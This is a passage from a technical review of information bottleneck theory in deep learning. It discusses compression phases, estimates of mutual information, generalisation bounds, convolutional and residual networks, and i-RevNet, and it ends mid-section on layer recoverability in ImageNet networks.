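for all k hidden layers. They can still differ in how much they keep about the input, which places them at different points along the flat part of the bound. But compressing more doesn't cost a later layer any label information.

For a network that makes some errors, Fano's inequality limits how much label information the last hidden layer can be missing:

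H(Y|T_k) ≤ h(P) + P log₂(|Y| − 1)

Here P is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong, and h and |Y| are the coin entropy and the number of classes, as before. Since no earlier layer can have more than H(Y), the right-hand side also limits how far any two hidden layers can differ in label information. For equally common classes, the limits are:

| Classes | Share of errors | Label information in total, in bits | Largest possible difference between layers, in bits |
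|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 0% | log₂ of the number of classes | 0 |
| 2 | 3% | 1 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1% | 3.32 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 25% | 9.97 | 3.3 |

The trade-off is therefore almost impossible for an accurate digit classifier, but there is plenty of room for it in a network that misclassifies a quarter of the photographs in a 1,000-class task. The choice of images also matters, because many deep networks make no errors on their training images. On those images the layers must tie exactly, even if they could differ on new ones.

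The proof for error-free networks doesn't cover Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's labels, which are slightly random. But the input almost determines those labels, so the best possible predictor would be wrong at most 0.5% of the time. In a network that predicts that well, the layers differ by less than 0.05 bits. Any larger difference must come from avoidable errors by the network or from the bins.

The data processing inequality prevents a narrow layer from having more label information than the layers before it. In an error-free network whose layers form a chain, a narrow layer has exactly as much label information as the widest layer or the raw pixels, so I(T;Y) is useless for choosing a layer.

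The same MNIST experiments also tested whether narrowness forces compression, and showed that even two noisy units can preserve a lot of irrelevant detail. The network had a hidden layer of two units, with noise added, between layers of 800 units. When Kolchinsky and colleagues trained it for accuracy alone, the two units kept an estimated 11.5 bits of information about the image, far more than the 3.3 bits needed to specify the label. The digits formed spread-out clouds, which shrank to compact clusters only when the objective rewarded compression.

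### The replies

The dispute began while the paper by Saxe and colleagues was still under review. As Lorenzen and colleagues recount, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a response entitled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They wrote that Saxe and colleagues didn't know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and they presented a ReLU network that went through both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two further estimators and still found no compression in ReLU layers. Later, Noshad and colleagues applied their own estimator to the ReLU example and saw both phases.

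Better estimation could not have settled the matter, because measuring a noiseless network requires assuming some noise or some bins, and different assumptions define different quantities. An accurate estimate of one quantity does not necessarily provide evidence about the others.

Still, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby were right that ReLU networks can compress. In *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018) trained networks with layers of 1,000, 500, 250, 100 and 2 units. They generated each input of 500 numbers from 100 hidden ones, and the label was the sign of the first hidden number. The other 99 were irrelevant, so a network could discard much of the information in its input. One network used ReLU in two of its layers, and another used hardtanh, a version of tanh made of straight lines. In both, I(X;T) fell in all the hidden layers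 after at most a short initial rise, and both networks were more than 99% accurate on new data.

Gabrié and colleagues let training adjust only part of each weight matrix, because their formula for I(X;T) requires it, and for the measurement they assumed noise that the networks didn't have. Even so, their result contradicts any general rule that ReLU layers don't compress. It also goes against the narrow-layer claim, since compression was no more pronounced in the deeper layers, which were also the narrower ones.

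Lorenzen and colleagues measured the mutual information exactly by training 8-bit quantised networks, whose neurons can output only 256 different values. Because the network itself computes with these values, its states can be counted without any assumptions about bins or noise. They trained 50 networks with each activation on the original task. With tanh, only the output layer and the last hidden layer, which has three neurons, went through a compression phase. With ReLU, only the output layer did. Binning alone therefore does not explain the compression in tanh networks, but the compression was much less widespread than the original plots suggested.

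Lorenzen and colleagues' MNIST experiment is the best evidence here that width matters. The hidden ReLU layers had 16, 8, 4 and 2 neurons, and the two-neuron layer fed a ten-neuron output layer. Using exact measurement, they found small compression phases in the ReLU layers, including the two-neuron one. When they widened or removed the bottleneck, the hidden layers no longer lost any measurable information. A convolutional network didn't lose any either. However, the narrow network was only about 90% accurate, while the wider ones exceeded 95%. Two 8-bit neurons have 65,536 joint states, slightly fewer than the 70,000 images in MNIST, so the width alone forced only a little of the loss.

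Lorenzen and colleagues draw on a review by Bernhard Geiger to list six studies that found a compression phase, six that didn't, and nine with mixed results. A 2026 report describes expansion followed by compression in language models as well.

A more recent defence of the theory changes what counts as compression. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, build their measure on synergy, the information that input features provide only in combination. In place of I(X;T), they use the complexity term

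(1/2N) Σ [I(X^{−i};Q) + I(X^i;Q)]

where X^i is one of the N features, X^{−i} is all the others together, and Q is a version of the network's output that gives more weight to correct predictions. The term is low when no single feature, and no set with one feature missing, reveals much about the output.

Suppose the input consists of two random bits and the network always answers correctly. The complexity is 0.5 bits if the answer copies the first bit. It is 0 if the answer is "on" when exactly one of the two bits is on, because neither bit alone gives any information about the answer. In the original theory these two outputs are equally compressed, since each keeps one bit of the input's two bits of information.

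With this measure, Westphal and colleagues found compression phases for all five activations they tried, including ReLU, and in residual networks of up to 110 layers. The standard measure showed compression only for tanh. The new pattern is more regular than any obtained with I(X;T), but it can't show that the original claim was right, because a network can become more synergistic without discarding more of its input. The measure also doesn't help in choosing a layer, because it compares the input with the output and so gives each training run a single path in the information plane instead of one for each layer.

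### What a measured I(X;T) says about a layer

A measured I(X;T) indicates roughly how many groups of inputs a layer keeps apart at a chosen resolution. For instance, 3 bits corresponds to eight equally common groups. If the measurement falls during training while the resolution stays the same, the layer's representations really have moved closer together.

Comparisons between layers are much weaker, because the resolution may not mean the same thing in each layer. Saxe and colleagues give the example of a linear network with one hidden neuron. If the neuron's output has a variance of 1 and the assumed noise also has a variance of 1, the neuron carries 0.5 bits. Multiplying its incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network computing the same function, but the neuron now carries 3.3 bits. The same rescaling works for ReLU, so it could change which layer of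 a ReLU network appears most compressed without changing the network's outputs.

Assuming noise or binning the activations also removes the guarantee that measured information never increases from one layer to the next, because the network doesn't pass on the noisy or rounded values. When Lorenzen and colleagues measured a ReLU network with 30 bins, a later layer appeared to have more label information than an earlier one. This is impossible in a simple chain of layers, so the increase must be a measurement error.

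A layer can discard irrelevant information even when its total information about the input, I(X;T), does not fall. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on inputs with 30 relevant and 70 irrelevant numbers. I(X;T) showed no compression overall, but information about the irrelevant numbers rose at first and then fell while the network was still learning the relevant ones.

A low reading is thus a reason to check a layer for clusters. Comparing distances between inputs of the same class with distances between inputs of different classes, as Goldfeld and colleagues did, can show whether the clusters correspond to the labels. This comparison also works in wide layers.

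## Whether a compressed layer explains accuracy on new data

Saxe and colleagues' ReLU networks generalised without a compression phase. Even so, a theorem linking a layer's compression to accuracy on new data would give researchers a reason to examine compressed layers first. Attempts to prove such a theorem put a limit on the generalisation gap, which is the average loss on new examples minus the average loss on the training examples. The encoder φ_l consists of all layers up to and including layer l, and its output is the representation T_l.

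### An encoder that memorises the training labels

The thesis *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* includes an unpublished 2019 paper in which Shwartz-Ziv, Amichai Painsky and Tishby proposed such a limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap would be at most

√((2^I(X;T_l) + log(2/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples. Each bit that a layer drops would then be worth about as much as doubling the training set. But Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, point out that the proof is incomplete and treats the encoder as independent of the training data. In practice, training fits the encoder to exactly those examples.

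*Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) gives a simple counterexample to the idea that compression ensures accuracy on new data. The task has two equally common labels, "on" and "off", and the encoder has a single on-off output. The encoder outputs the correct label for each training image, as if from a lookup table, and "off" for every other image. It makes no errors on the training images but is wrong on about half of the new ones.

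Yet this encoder looks perfectly compressed, because it has only two possible outputs and so keeps at most 1 bit about the input. On the training images it also has the full bit of label information, which puts it at the best possible position on the information plane. With 10,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the 2019 formula would limit the gap to less than 2 percentage points, but the real gap is about 50 points.

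A representation that carries few bits can still be hard to learn from, even when the encoder is fixed in advance. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues describe a distribution in which one input occurs 99% of the time and many rare inputs share the remaining 1%. Such a distribution can have more than 2⁹⁰ rare inputs and an entropy of only 1 bit. If the labels of the rare inputs follow no pattern, no realistic training set is large enough to get the error below half a per cent.

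### A bound with two terms

Kawaguchi and colleagues first repair the result for a fixed encoder. They replace I(X;T) with

I(X;T|Y) = I(X;T) − I(T;Y)

which is the information a layer keeps about the input beyond what it reveals about the label. In the earlier example with two cats and two dogs, a layer that records the exact picture keeps 1 superfluous bit, and the cat-or-dog layer keeps none. The number of bits now appears directly in the formula and no longer as an exponent.

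For an encoder that learns from the training set S, they add a second quantity. With high probability,

gap ≲ min over l of √((I(X;T_l|Y) + I(φ_l;S)) / n)

where ≲ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The constants must depend on the data, because the distribution with the rare inputs would otherwise violate the formula. This was the first rigorous generalisation bound based on the information bottleneck for learned encoders.

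The encoder term, I(φ_l;S), is the number of bits of information the trained encoder contains about its training set. It is zero if training would produce the same encoder from any training set. The memorising encoder, at the other extreme, outputs "on" for exactly the training images with that label, so anyone who could inspect it fully could list half of the training set. Its encoder term grows at least in proportion to n, so dividing by n no longer makes the bound small, and the bound allows the large gap that the 2019 formula wrongly excluded.

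Kawaguchi and colleagues also extend the bound to binned measurements by adding a penalty for how much the rounding could change the network's loss. Coarser bins lower the measured information but can raise this penalty, so a researcher can't improve the guarantee just by choosing coarser bins.

### Which layer gives the tightest bound

The representation term, I(X;T|Y), can't increase with depth because, by the data processing inequality, a later layer can't contain more information about the input than an earlier one. The encoder term can't decrease, since a deeper encoder includes all the weights of a shallower one and so contains at least as much information about the training set. At the input, the encoder term is zero because no learned weights come before it, and the representation term is at its largest.

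Kawaguchi and colleagues estimated both terms in 540 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For the network with the lowest test loss, they report these values:

| Point in the network | Representation term | Encoder term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 57,800 | 0 | 57,800 |
| After the first convolution | 17,800 | 3,700 | 21,500 |
| After the first group of residual layers | 15,400 | 949,000 | 964,000 |
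| After the second group | 7,700 | 2,125,000 | 2,132,000 |
| After the third group | 5,300 | 5,824,000 | 5,830,000 |

The sum is smallest after the first convolution and about 270 times as large after the third group, where the representation is most compressed. The first convolution has a small sum because it has few weights and has therefore learned little from the training set. Anyone who used this bound to choose a layer would pick one near the start of the network, where training has had hardly any effect, which is nearly the opposite of what would support the narrow-layer claim.

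These estimates are crude. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits, yet the estimate for the input is more than twice that. The researchers also chose the assumed noise so that the estimated information would not rise with depth, which partly accounts for the fall in the representation term. Even the smallest sum gives a square root of about 1 for the 15,000 training images, which is too large to be a useful limit on an error rate. Still, the encoder term rises so steeply that a twofold error would not move the minimum to a deeper layer.

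Other bounds are tightest at other layers. He, Yu and Goldfeld (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, compare how a layer represents training data and new data. When they measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the bound gets smaller with every layer. When they use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match the other, the distance is smallest at a layer they call the "generalization funnel". All these bounds concern the accuracy of the whole network. The layer that gives the tightest bound is the most convenient one to use in the proof, but it needn't be where most of the learned structure lies.

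### Do the two terms predict the gap?

A bound that is useless as a guarantee might still rank networks correctly, so Kawaguchi and colleagues checked how well their estimates predicted the gap in loss across the 540 networks. In the table, the Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and the rank correlation depends only on the order of the networks.

| Quantity | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
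|---|---|---|
| Representation term, lowest over layers | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Representation term, averaged over layers | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Encoder term for the whole network | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Sum of both terms at the last hidden layer measured | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Sum of both terms, lowest over layers | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Training loss | −0.84 | −0.81 |

The sum predicts the gap well when minimized over the layers, as in the theorem, but poorly when taken at the last hidden layer, where compression is strongest. The last row of the table weakens the case for both terms, because networks that fitted their training images more closely had larger gaps, and the training loss alone predicts the gap about as well as the sum does. Training error predicts the gap in error rate better than the sum does, with a Pearson correlation of −0.88 against 0.76.

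Kawaguchi and colleagues also trained small networks to sort points in a plane into five classes while holding compression nearly constant, as measured by the estimated I(X;T) of the last hidden layer. The representation term had a correlation of 0.38 with the gap, the encoder term 0.02, and the sum 0.41 after rescaling. The proof shows why the encoder term is needed, but the term added very little in this experiment.

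### Describing the weights in bits

The encoder term is hard to estimate because a network has so many weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, relate it to the number of bits needed to write the weights down:

I(φ_l;S) ≤ H(φ_l) ≤ H(θ) ≤ E[L(θ)]

Here θ is the weights, stored with finite precision, and E[L(θ)] is the average length of their description in some code. The encoder can't contain more information about the training set than its own entropy. The weights determine the encoder, so their entropy is at least as large, and no code can be shorter on average than the entropy. If the weights take 1,000 bits to describe on average, the encoder term is at most 1,000 bits. A small encoder term doesn't imply a short description, since random untrained weights can take many bits to describe and contain no information about the training set.

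Nobody knows the shortest description of a trained network, so Yang and colleagues measure a related quantity, the prequential regret. Suppose Alice has a set of labelled images and Bob has the same images without labels. Both start with the same untrained network and training procedure. Alice sends the labels in blocks. With ten classes, the first block takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per label. Both train on that block, and Alice uses the network's predictions to encode the next one. A label to which the network gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Once Bob has all the labels, he can reproduce the final network without receiving any weights.

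The regret is the total cost of the labels minus what they would cost with the final network's predictions:

R = L_preq − L̂

A label that had probability 1/4 when Alice sent it and has probability 1/2 according to the final network adds 2 − 1 = 1 bit to the regret. Yang and colleagues prove that the average regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, measured against the weights that the same procedure tends to produce. The proof assumes a condition that they can't check directly. This condition can fail if the network fits its training labels badly, or if the weights almost identify those labels, as they would in strong memorisation.

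They also derive a guarantee about new data from the regret, but it is too weak to exclude anything. It applies to a random split of labelled examples into a training set and a test set, and rules out only outcomes with a probability below 1 divided by the number of possible splits. Suppose a fixed set of predictions contains exactly as many errors as there are test examples. A random split puts all of those errors in the test set with a probability of exactly 1 divided by the number of splits, so the guarantee allows even complete failure on the test set.

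The main support for the regret is thus experimental. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues trained 540 residual networks with the same combinations of depth, weight decay, batch size and random seed as Kawaguchi and colleagues, and divided the training images into at most 40 blocks. The regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with both the gap in loss and the gap in error rate. On CIFAR-100, they trained 99 networks of 18 to 152 layers and again found correlations above 0.9. Three badly underfitted networks had negative regret, and a negative number can't be an upper limit on any description length.

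The comparison with the earlier measures may not be quite fair. Yang and colleagues copied the CIFAR-10 correlations for those measures from the 2023 paper, whose 540 networks include some with training accuracy as low as 54%, but they left out their own networks with training accuracy below 85%.

A high correlation between the regret and the generalisation gap is also less surprising than it looks, because the two are close to being estimates of the same thing. Each is an average loss on images the network has not trained on, minus the final training loss. The regret per image uses training images before the network has trained on them, while the generalisation gap uses test images. The regret is still useful because it can be computed without a test set.

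Regret can't help with choosing a layer, however, because it depends only on the network's output probabilities and gives one number for the whole training run. Two networks that make the same predictions throughout training have the same regret, even if their learned structure lies in different layers.

### Comparing compression and accuracy directly

Nothnagel and Geiger measured compression in individual layers of their binary networks at the end of training and compared it with accuracy on new data. Lower I(X;T) went with higher validation accuracy in some groups of networks and lower accuracy in others, depending on the architecture and the data set, among other things. They found statistically significant rank correlations in both directions, with absolute values above 0.5. Geometric measures may track generalisation more consistently. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*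 (2026) reports that Ansuini and colleagues found better generalisation in networks whose late layers had a lower intrinsic dimension.

Cheong (2025) measured both geometry and information in a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Information Theory and Geometry*. Cheong trained a larger and a smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The larger network reached 75% accuracy on test images from CIFAR-10 and 91% on those from Fashion-MNIST, and the smaller one reached 63% and 88%.

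The geometric measure is the ratio of the spread of representations within each class to the distances between the class averages. In all four cases, this ratio fell by a roughly constant factor from one layer to the next, so later layers were more tightly clustered. All the networks clustered their training images more tightly than their test images. But this difference grew along with the generalisation gap in only one case, the smaller network on CIFAR-10, where overfitting was worst.

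To measure information, Cheong retrained the layers after a given point to predict arbitrary new labels for the images. If the retrained layers fail, the representation at that point has either lost the details that distinguish images of the same class or holds them in a form those layers can't use. By this measure too, later layers were more compressed, but there was no compression phase. In the smaller network, one layer on each data set gained decodable detail during training.

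Cheong's experiments show that the amount of compression is a poor guide to the generalisation gap. Cheong concludes that compression isn't necessary for generalisation, which is a stronger claim than the experiments support. All four networks compressed more with depth, so the experiments don't show what happens without compression. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026), a larger study of the same two kinds of compression, still presents the link to generalisation as a conjecture.

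Cheong also asks whether the networks compress with depth simply because they narrow. On CIFAR-10, the larger network's three measured layers have 16,384, 8,192 and 4,096 values. When information is measured at a later layer, fewer layers remain to be retrained, so a low score may also partly reflect a weaker decoder. But width and the decoder don't fully explain the results, because the second layer of the smaller network has 288 values and the same layers after it on both data sets, yet its decodable information behaved very differently on the two.

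## Convolutional networks in the information plane

Most of the networks discussed so far have fully connected layers with a few neurons each, but image classifiers are mainly convolutional and far larger. For a photograph of 32 × 32 pixels, the first convolution of VGG16 outputs 64 feature maps of 1,024 values each, or 65,536 numbers. Estimating how many bits of information such a layer contains about its input is so hard that the answer depends largely on the method.

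### More possible states than images

Nothnagel and Geiger demonstrated the problem with random binary strings. They generated 1,000 strings and estimated the entropy from how often each one occurred. The estimates were too low for strings longer than about seven values, and they levelled off at log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, the result when every string occurs only once. Twenty fair coin flips, for example, have an entropy of 20 bits, but this method cannot give an estimate above 10 bits from 1,000 samples. By their criterion, 10,000 images are enough for a layer of ten binary neurons. When they trained networks with convolutions, they measured only the binary layers after the convolutions.

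Li and Liu (2019), in *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks*, did measure the convolutional layers, and their estimates reached the same kind of ceiling. They trained tanh networks on 10,000 images from MNIST and 10,000 from Fashion-MNIST, joined all the feature maps of a layer into one long vector, and sorted its values into bins 0.67 wide, so each value could fall into one of about three bins. They varied the number of channels from 1 to 12, the kernels from 3 × 3 to 11 × 11 and the depth from 2 to 10, and added a pooling layer to some networks. The convolutional layers always stayed at about 13.3 bits of information about the image and 3.3 bits about the label. Only the output layer changed, gaining information throughout training. Li and Liu concluded that these networks have no compression phase.

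But 13.3 and 3.3 are log₂ 10,000 and log₂ 10, the highest possible values. Every image had its own combination of bins, which identifies the image and therefore its label. An untrained layer that keeps the images apart gets the same values, so the result doesn't show that training left the layers unchanged. Nor is it a reason to prefer narrow layers, since even single-channel layers stayed at these maximums. Width did make a difference at the output, where networks with more channels ended up with more label information on test images.

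Spiridonov and colleagues avoid the ceiling by studying one patch at a time. Other researchers study whole layers without counting states.

### Comparing images in pairs

A kernel method starts from the distances between representations. For a batch of N images, it builds a matrix A of similarities and calculates an entropy from the matrix's eigenvalues λ:

A_ij = (1/N) exp(−‖T_i − T_j‖² / σ²)

S(A) = −Σ λ_i log₂ λ_i

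Here T_i is the layer's output for image i, and σ sets how close two outputs must be to count as similar. If 100 images all have very different outputs, S is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. If the outputs form ten tight clusters of ten images each, S is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

An earlier version of the method built one similarity matrix per channel and multiplied the matrices entry by entry. Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues (2019), in *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Rényi's Entropy*, explain why this fails with many channels. If two images have a similarity of 0.9 in every channel, the product is 0.53 over 6 channels but about 4 × 10⁻²⁴ over 512, so the images appear to have nothing in common. When Jónsson, Cherubini and Eleftheriou (2020), in *Convergence Behavior of DNNs with Mutual-Information-Based Regularization*, applied the earlier version to VGG16, which has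 up to 512 channels, the estimates violated the data processing inequality.

Wickstrøm and colleagues instead calculate one distance for the whole stack of feature maps and choose one σ for each layer. *Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Tensor Kernels and Matrix-Based Entropy* (2023) reports results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, averaged over two training runs. On the training images, several layers went through a fitting phase, then a compression phase. On the test images, compression was visible only in the output layer. The network classified nearly 100% of the training images and about 90% of the test images correctly, so compression was strongest on images it had already fitted.

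That raises the possibility that compression is a sign of overfitting. Early stopping, a common precaution against overfitting, ends training once accuracy on separate validation images stops improving. In a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, Wickstrøm and colleagues found that a strict early-stopping setting would have ended training before several of the layers compressed. They are cautious about linking compression to overfitting, because large networks sometimes generalise better after longer training.

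Their choice of σ matters for the narrow-layer claim. For each layer, they pick the value that makes the similarity matrix most like one built from the labels. This helps the method detect clusters of images with the same label, but it weakens comparisons between layers because each layer has its own resolution. Still, the estimates satisfied the data processing inequality at every step of VGG16 but one.

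*Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) reported a similar rise and fall in layer entropy when VGG16 and ResNet10 were trained on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs.

### Reconstructing the image from a layer

Another approach is to train a second network, a decoder, to recover the image from a layer's output. Darlow and Storkey (2019), in *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?*, used a decoder called PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel from the layer's output and the pixels already predicted. If q(X|T) is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct image, then

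I(X;T) ≥ H(X) + E[log q(X|T)]

where E is the average over images. Nobody knows the entropy H(X) of natural images, but it doesn't change during training, so the right-hand side can still show a rise or fall.

Darlow and Storkey trained a 21-layer ResNet on CINIC-10, a set of 270,000 small photographs in ten classes. They used a third of the images to train the network, a third to train the decoders and a third for the measurements. Information about the image rose for the first five to ten epochs and then fell:

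| Point in the ResNet | Fall in measured information, in bits |
|---|---|
| After the second of three groups of residual layers | 385 |
| After the third group | 173 |
| After the final average pooling | 97 |

Pooling reduces the third group's output to one-sixteenth as many values. The pooled layer lost the least information during training, but it still contains the least in total because pooling discards information even in an untrained network. "Most compressed" can therefore mean either the layer that contains the least information or the layer that lost the most during training, which are different layers in this network.

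The decoders can also generate images, which show what kind of information a layer has lost. Images generated from the third group after ten epochs still had the original background colours. By the end of training, the colours of backgrounds and vehicles varied, but images generated from a horse still showed a horse. The second group had lost more than twice as many bits, yet images generated from it kept their structure and varied only in hue and colour. The number of bits lost is a poor guide to whether they mattered for the decision.

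Darlow and Storkey also trained the same architecture as an autoencoder, a network whose task is to reproduce its input. It compressed too, which is surprising because no part of the image is irrelevant to that task. They suggest that the autoencoder discarded some information to make the rest easier to decode. The measurement method may also account for part of the compression, because a decoder detects only the information it can use, and the PixelCNN++ decoders were still improving when the researchers stopped training them after 250 epochs, or about 15 days each. A fall in measured information during training therefore does not by itself show that a network is discarding what its task doesn't need.

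In *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks*, Schneider and Prabhushankar (2023) used a simpler decoder and measured the squared error of its reconstructions. They trained VGG-11, ResNet-10 and a single-layer network on four image sets, five times each. The error was roughly constant at first, then fell, then rose. These phases were clearest near the output and not noticeable near the input.

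They also proved that such phases occur in a single-layer network on idealised data. Each class has its own input features, which are strong (high in value) in half of its images and weak in the other half. Early in training, the network becomes confident only about the images with strong features, so a decoder can tell the two kinds apart from its output. Later it becomes confident about both. For example, if the probability of the correct class rises from 0.9 to 0.99 for images with strong features and from 0.5 to 0.98 for those with weak ones, a decoder can hardly distinguish them. This resembles the saturation of tanh neurons, and it gives a reason for compression near the output that doesn't depend on a layer having few units.

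### Why the studies disagree

The table compares these studies with some others on convolutional networks. Jónsson and colleagues got their result with a different method, MINE, which trains a neural network to estimate mutual information.

| Study | Network and images | Measurement | Fall during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Liu | Plain convolutional networks, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Bins | None |
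| Wickstrøm and colleagues | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Similarity of image pairs | Several layers on training images, only the output on test images |
| Jónsson and colleagues | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | MINE | Deep layers from the first epoch, little or none in early layers |
| Darlow and Storkey | ResNet, CINIC-10 | PixelCNN++ decoder | Largest in the earliest layer compared |
| Schneider and Prabhushankar | VGG-11 and ResNet-10, four image sets | Reconstruction error | Clearest near the output |
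| Westphal and colleagues | ResNets of 20 to 110 layers, CIFAR-10 | Standard I(X;T) of the ten-unit output | Very little |
| Nothnagel and Geiger | LeNet5 with binary final layers, CIFAR-10 | Counts of binary states | Early in training |

Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed the earlier literature and argued that many of its conflicts are only apparent. In a network without noise, each estimator measures a different quantity, so results from two different estimators can't contradict each other, even if their graphs have the same axis labels.

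According to Geiger, most of these estimators depend on the geometry of the representations. An estimate can fall when the representations cluster, but it can also fall if they all shrink relative to the bins or the assumed noise. Weight decay can cause this shrinkage by pushing weights towards zero. The lower estimate would then suggest compression even if the arrangement of the representations had not changed.

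Geiger also discusses a case where width alone distorts the measurement. Schiemer and Ye trained a fully connected network with hidden layers of 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 neurons. Throughout training, the binned estimate of I(X;T) was lower for the first two-neuron layer than for the 12-neuron layer after it. The data processing inequality rules out that order for the true values. The estimate was lower because two neurons have fewer combinations of bins. Anyone who used such estimates to find the most compressed layer would tend to pick a narrow one, whether or not it had lost more information, and might take this as support for the narrow-layer claim.

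Geiger concludes that convolutional layers behave like invertible functions on the available images throughout training, so their mutual information estimates stay near the maximum whatever the network learns.

Measurements on networks with discrete values or built-in noise avoid the problem of infinite information, but they haven't produced a simple rule either. In Nothnagel and Geiger's experiments, a last hidden layer of ten binary neurons seemed to compress more after the convolutions of LeNet5 than at the end of a small fully connected network. Both layers had the same width, so the difference must have come from something earlier in the network. It could have been the convolutions, but LeNet5 also narrowed from 84 neurons to 10 at that layer, while the small network stayed at 10.

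*Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* covers about 500 trained models with eight architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers. Some of the models multiply each value in a layer by a random factor close to 1, and the paper proves that this makes I(X;T) finite for a wide range of activation functions. Low information didn't reliably go with tight class clusters, and the relationship reversed under some training settings. One reason is that strong noise lowers the information in a layer without bringing representations together.

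### Skip connections

In residual networks such as ResNet-50, a skip connection carries x unchanged past the narrow layer that helps compute r(x), so better estimators would not settle the narrow-layer question for these networks.

Suppose again that the data set has two cats and two dogs, and that x records exactly which picture the network received. If training makes r(x) zero for every picture, the narrow layer inside the block may hold no information, while the block's output still holds the full bit about the label. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because the output also receives x through the skip connection. Everything that reaches the output is captured only by the narrow layer and the skip connection together, and that combination is wider than x.

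Alomrani concludes that residual connections prevent hidden layers from being bottlenecks. This is true of layers inside a block, but the data processing inequality still applies from one sum x + r(x) to the next. Darlow and Storkey chose layers that no skip connection bypasses. A narrow layer inside a block may still compute an important correction, but its position doesn't guarantee that it does.

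Nor do skip connections guarantee that information survives. If r(x) happened to equal −x, the sum would be zero for every input.

### A network that keeps the whole image

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built a residual network in which such losses can't happen. The network splits the channels into two halves, x and x̃, and each block computes

x_{j+1} = S(x̃_j)

x̃_{j+1} = x_j + F(x̃_j)

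where F is a small stack of convolutions and S either leaves the values alone or rearranges them. To undo a block, one first recovers x̃_j by reversing S, then calculates F(x̃_j) and subtracts it from x̃_{j+1} to get x_j.

F doesn't have to be invertible, because the block keeps a copy of F's input. Suppose S changes nothing, x = 3, x̃ = 5, and F gives 10 for any positive number, so that its output alone can't show that the input was 5. The block outputs 5 and 3 + 10 = 13. Applying F to the 5 gives 10 again, and subtracting that from 13 recovers the 3.

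Ordinary networks also lose information when they reduce the resolution of their feature maps, for instance by max-pooling. i-RevNet instead moves each square of four neighbouring values into four separate channels, which reduces the resolution but keeps every value. It loses information only after the last block, where it averages each channel over all positions, applies ReLU and calculates scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

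| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 75.3% |
| RevNet, a partly invertible predecessor | 28 million | 74.8% |
| i-RevNet, with added channels | 181 million | 75.3% |
| i-RevNet, same size as the image throughout | 29 million | 73.3% |

The larger i-RevNet matches ResNet-50's accuracy but has seven times as many parameters. The smaller version, which has a similar number of parameters to ResNet-50, is two percentage points less accurate. When Jacobsen and colleagues ran this smaller version backwards on ImageNet's validation images, it reproduced them with an average relative error of 3 × 10⁻⁶.

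In the smaller version, the full representation has 150,528 values after every block, as many as the image, and I(X;T) never changes, so neither width nor lost information can distinguish one layer from another along this main path. Yet on 100 of the ImageNet classes, both a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier became steadily more accurate from layer to layer, with a larger jump over the last three. Learned structure can therefore build up without any narrowing or loss of information.

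The middle convolution in each F is narrow, with a quarter as many channels as the other two, but the information bypasses it, as in ResNet-50.

i-RevNet also shows how a network can compress geometrically while keeping all its information. After averaging over positions, the final representation has 3,072 channels, but the classifiers lost little accuracy until Jacobsen and colleagues kept fewer than about 200 principal components. Around a typical image, the 10,000 directions to which the output is most sensitive account for 97% of its total squared sensitivity. Changes in most of the other directions still reach the output, but they are very small. An estimator that adds noise or sorts values into bins could miss them and report a loss of information that never took place.

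These results don't show that ordinary networks keep all their information, and the decoder experiments suggest that their late layers lose usable detail. In i-RevNet, the output is the narrowest layer on the main path. A linear classifier trained on the layer before the output was slightly more accurate on the 100 classes than the output itself.

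## Nine ImageNet networks measured layer by layer

Estimates of the information in a whole convolutional layer depend heavily on the estimator. Spiridonov and colleagues measure something narrower, which they call recoverability: the share of a layer's input that a decoder can reconstruct from that layer's output. Recoverability compares a layer only with its own input, so losses in earlier layers don't lower it. They measured it in nine networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet with 5 convolutional layers to DenseNet121 with 120. This is the most direct comparison so far of how strongly individual convolutional layers compress.

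### How the measurement works

The researchers run 48,000 photographs through a trained network. For each layer, they pick one position in each photograph and record the patch that the layer's filters cover there, a list of d = C_in × K² numbers. They then apply the layer's weights, normalisation and activation function to the patch to get the layer's C_out outputs at that position.

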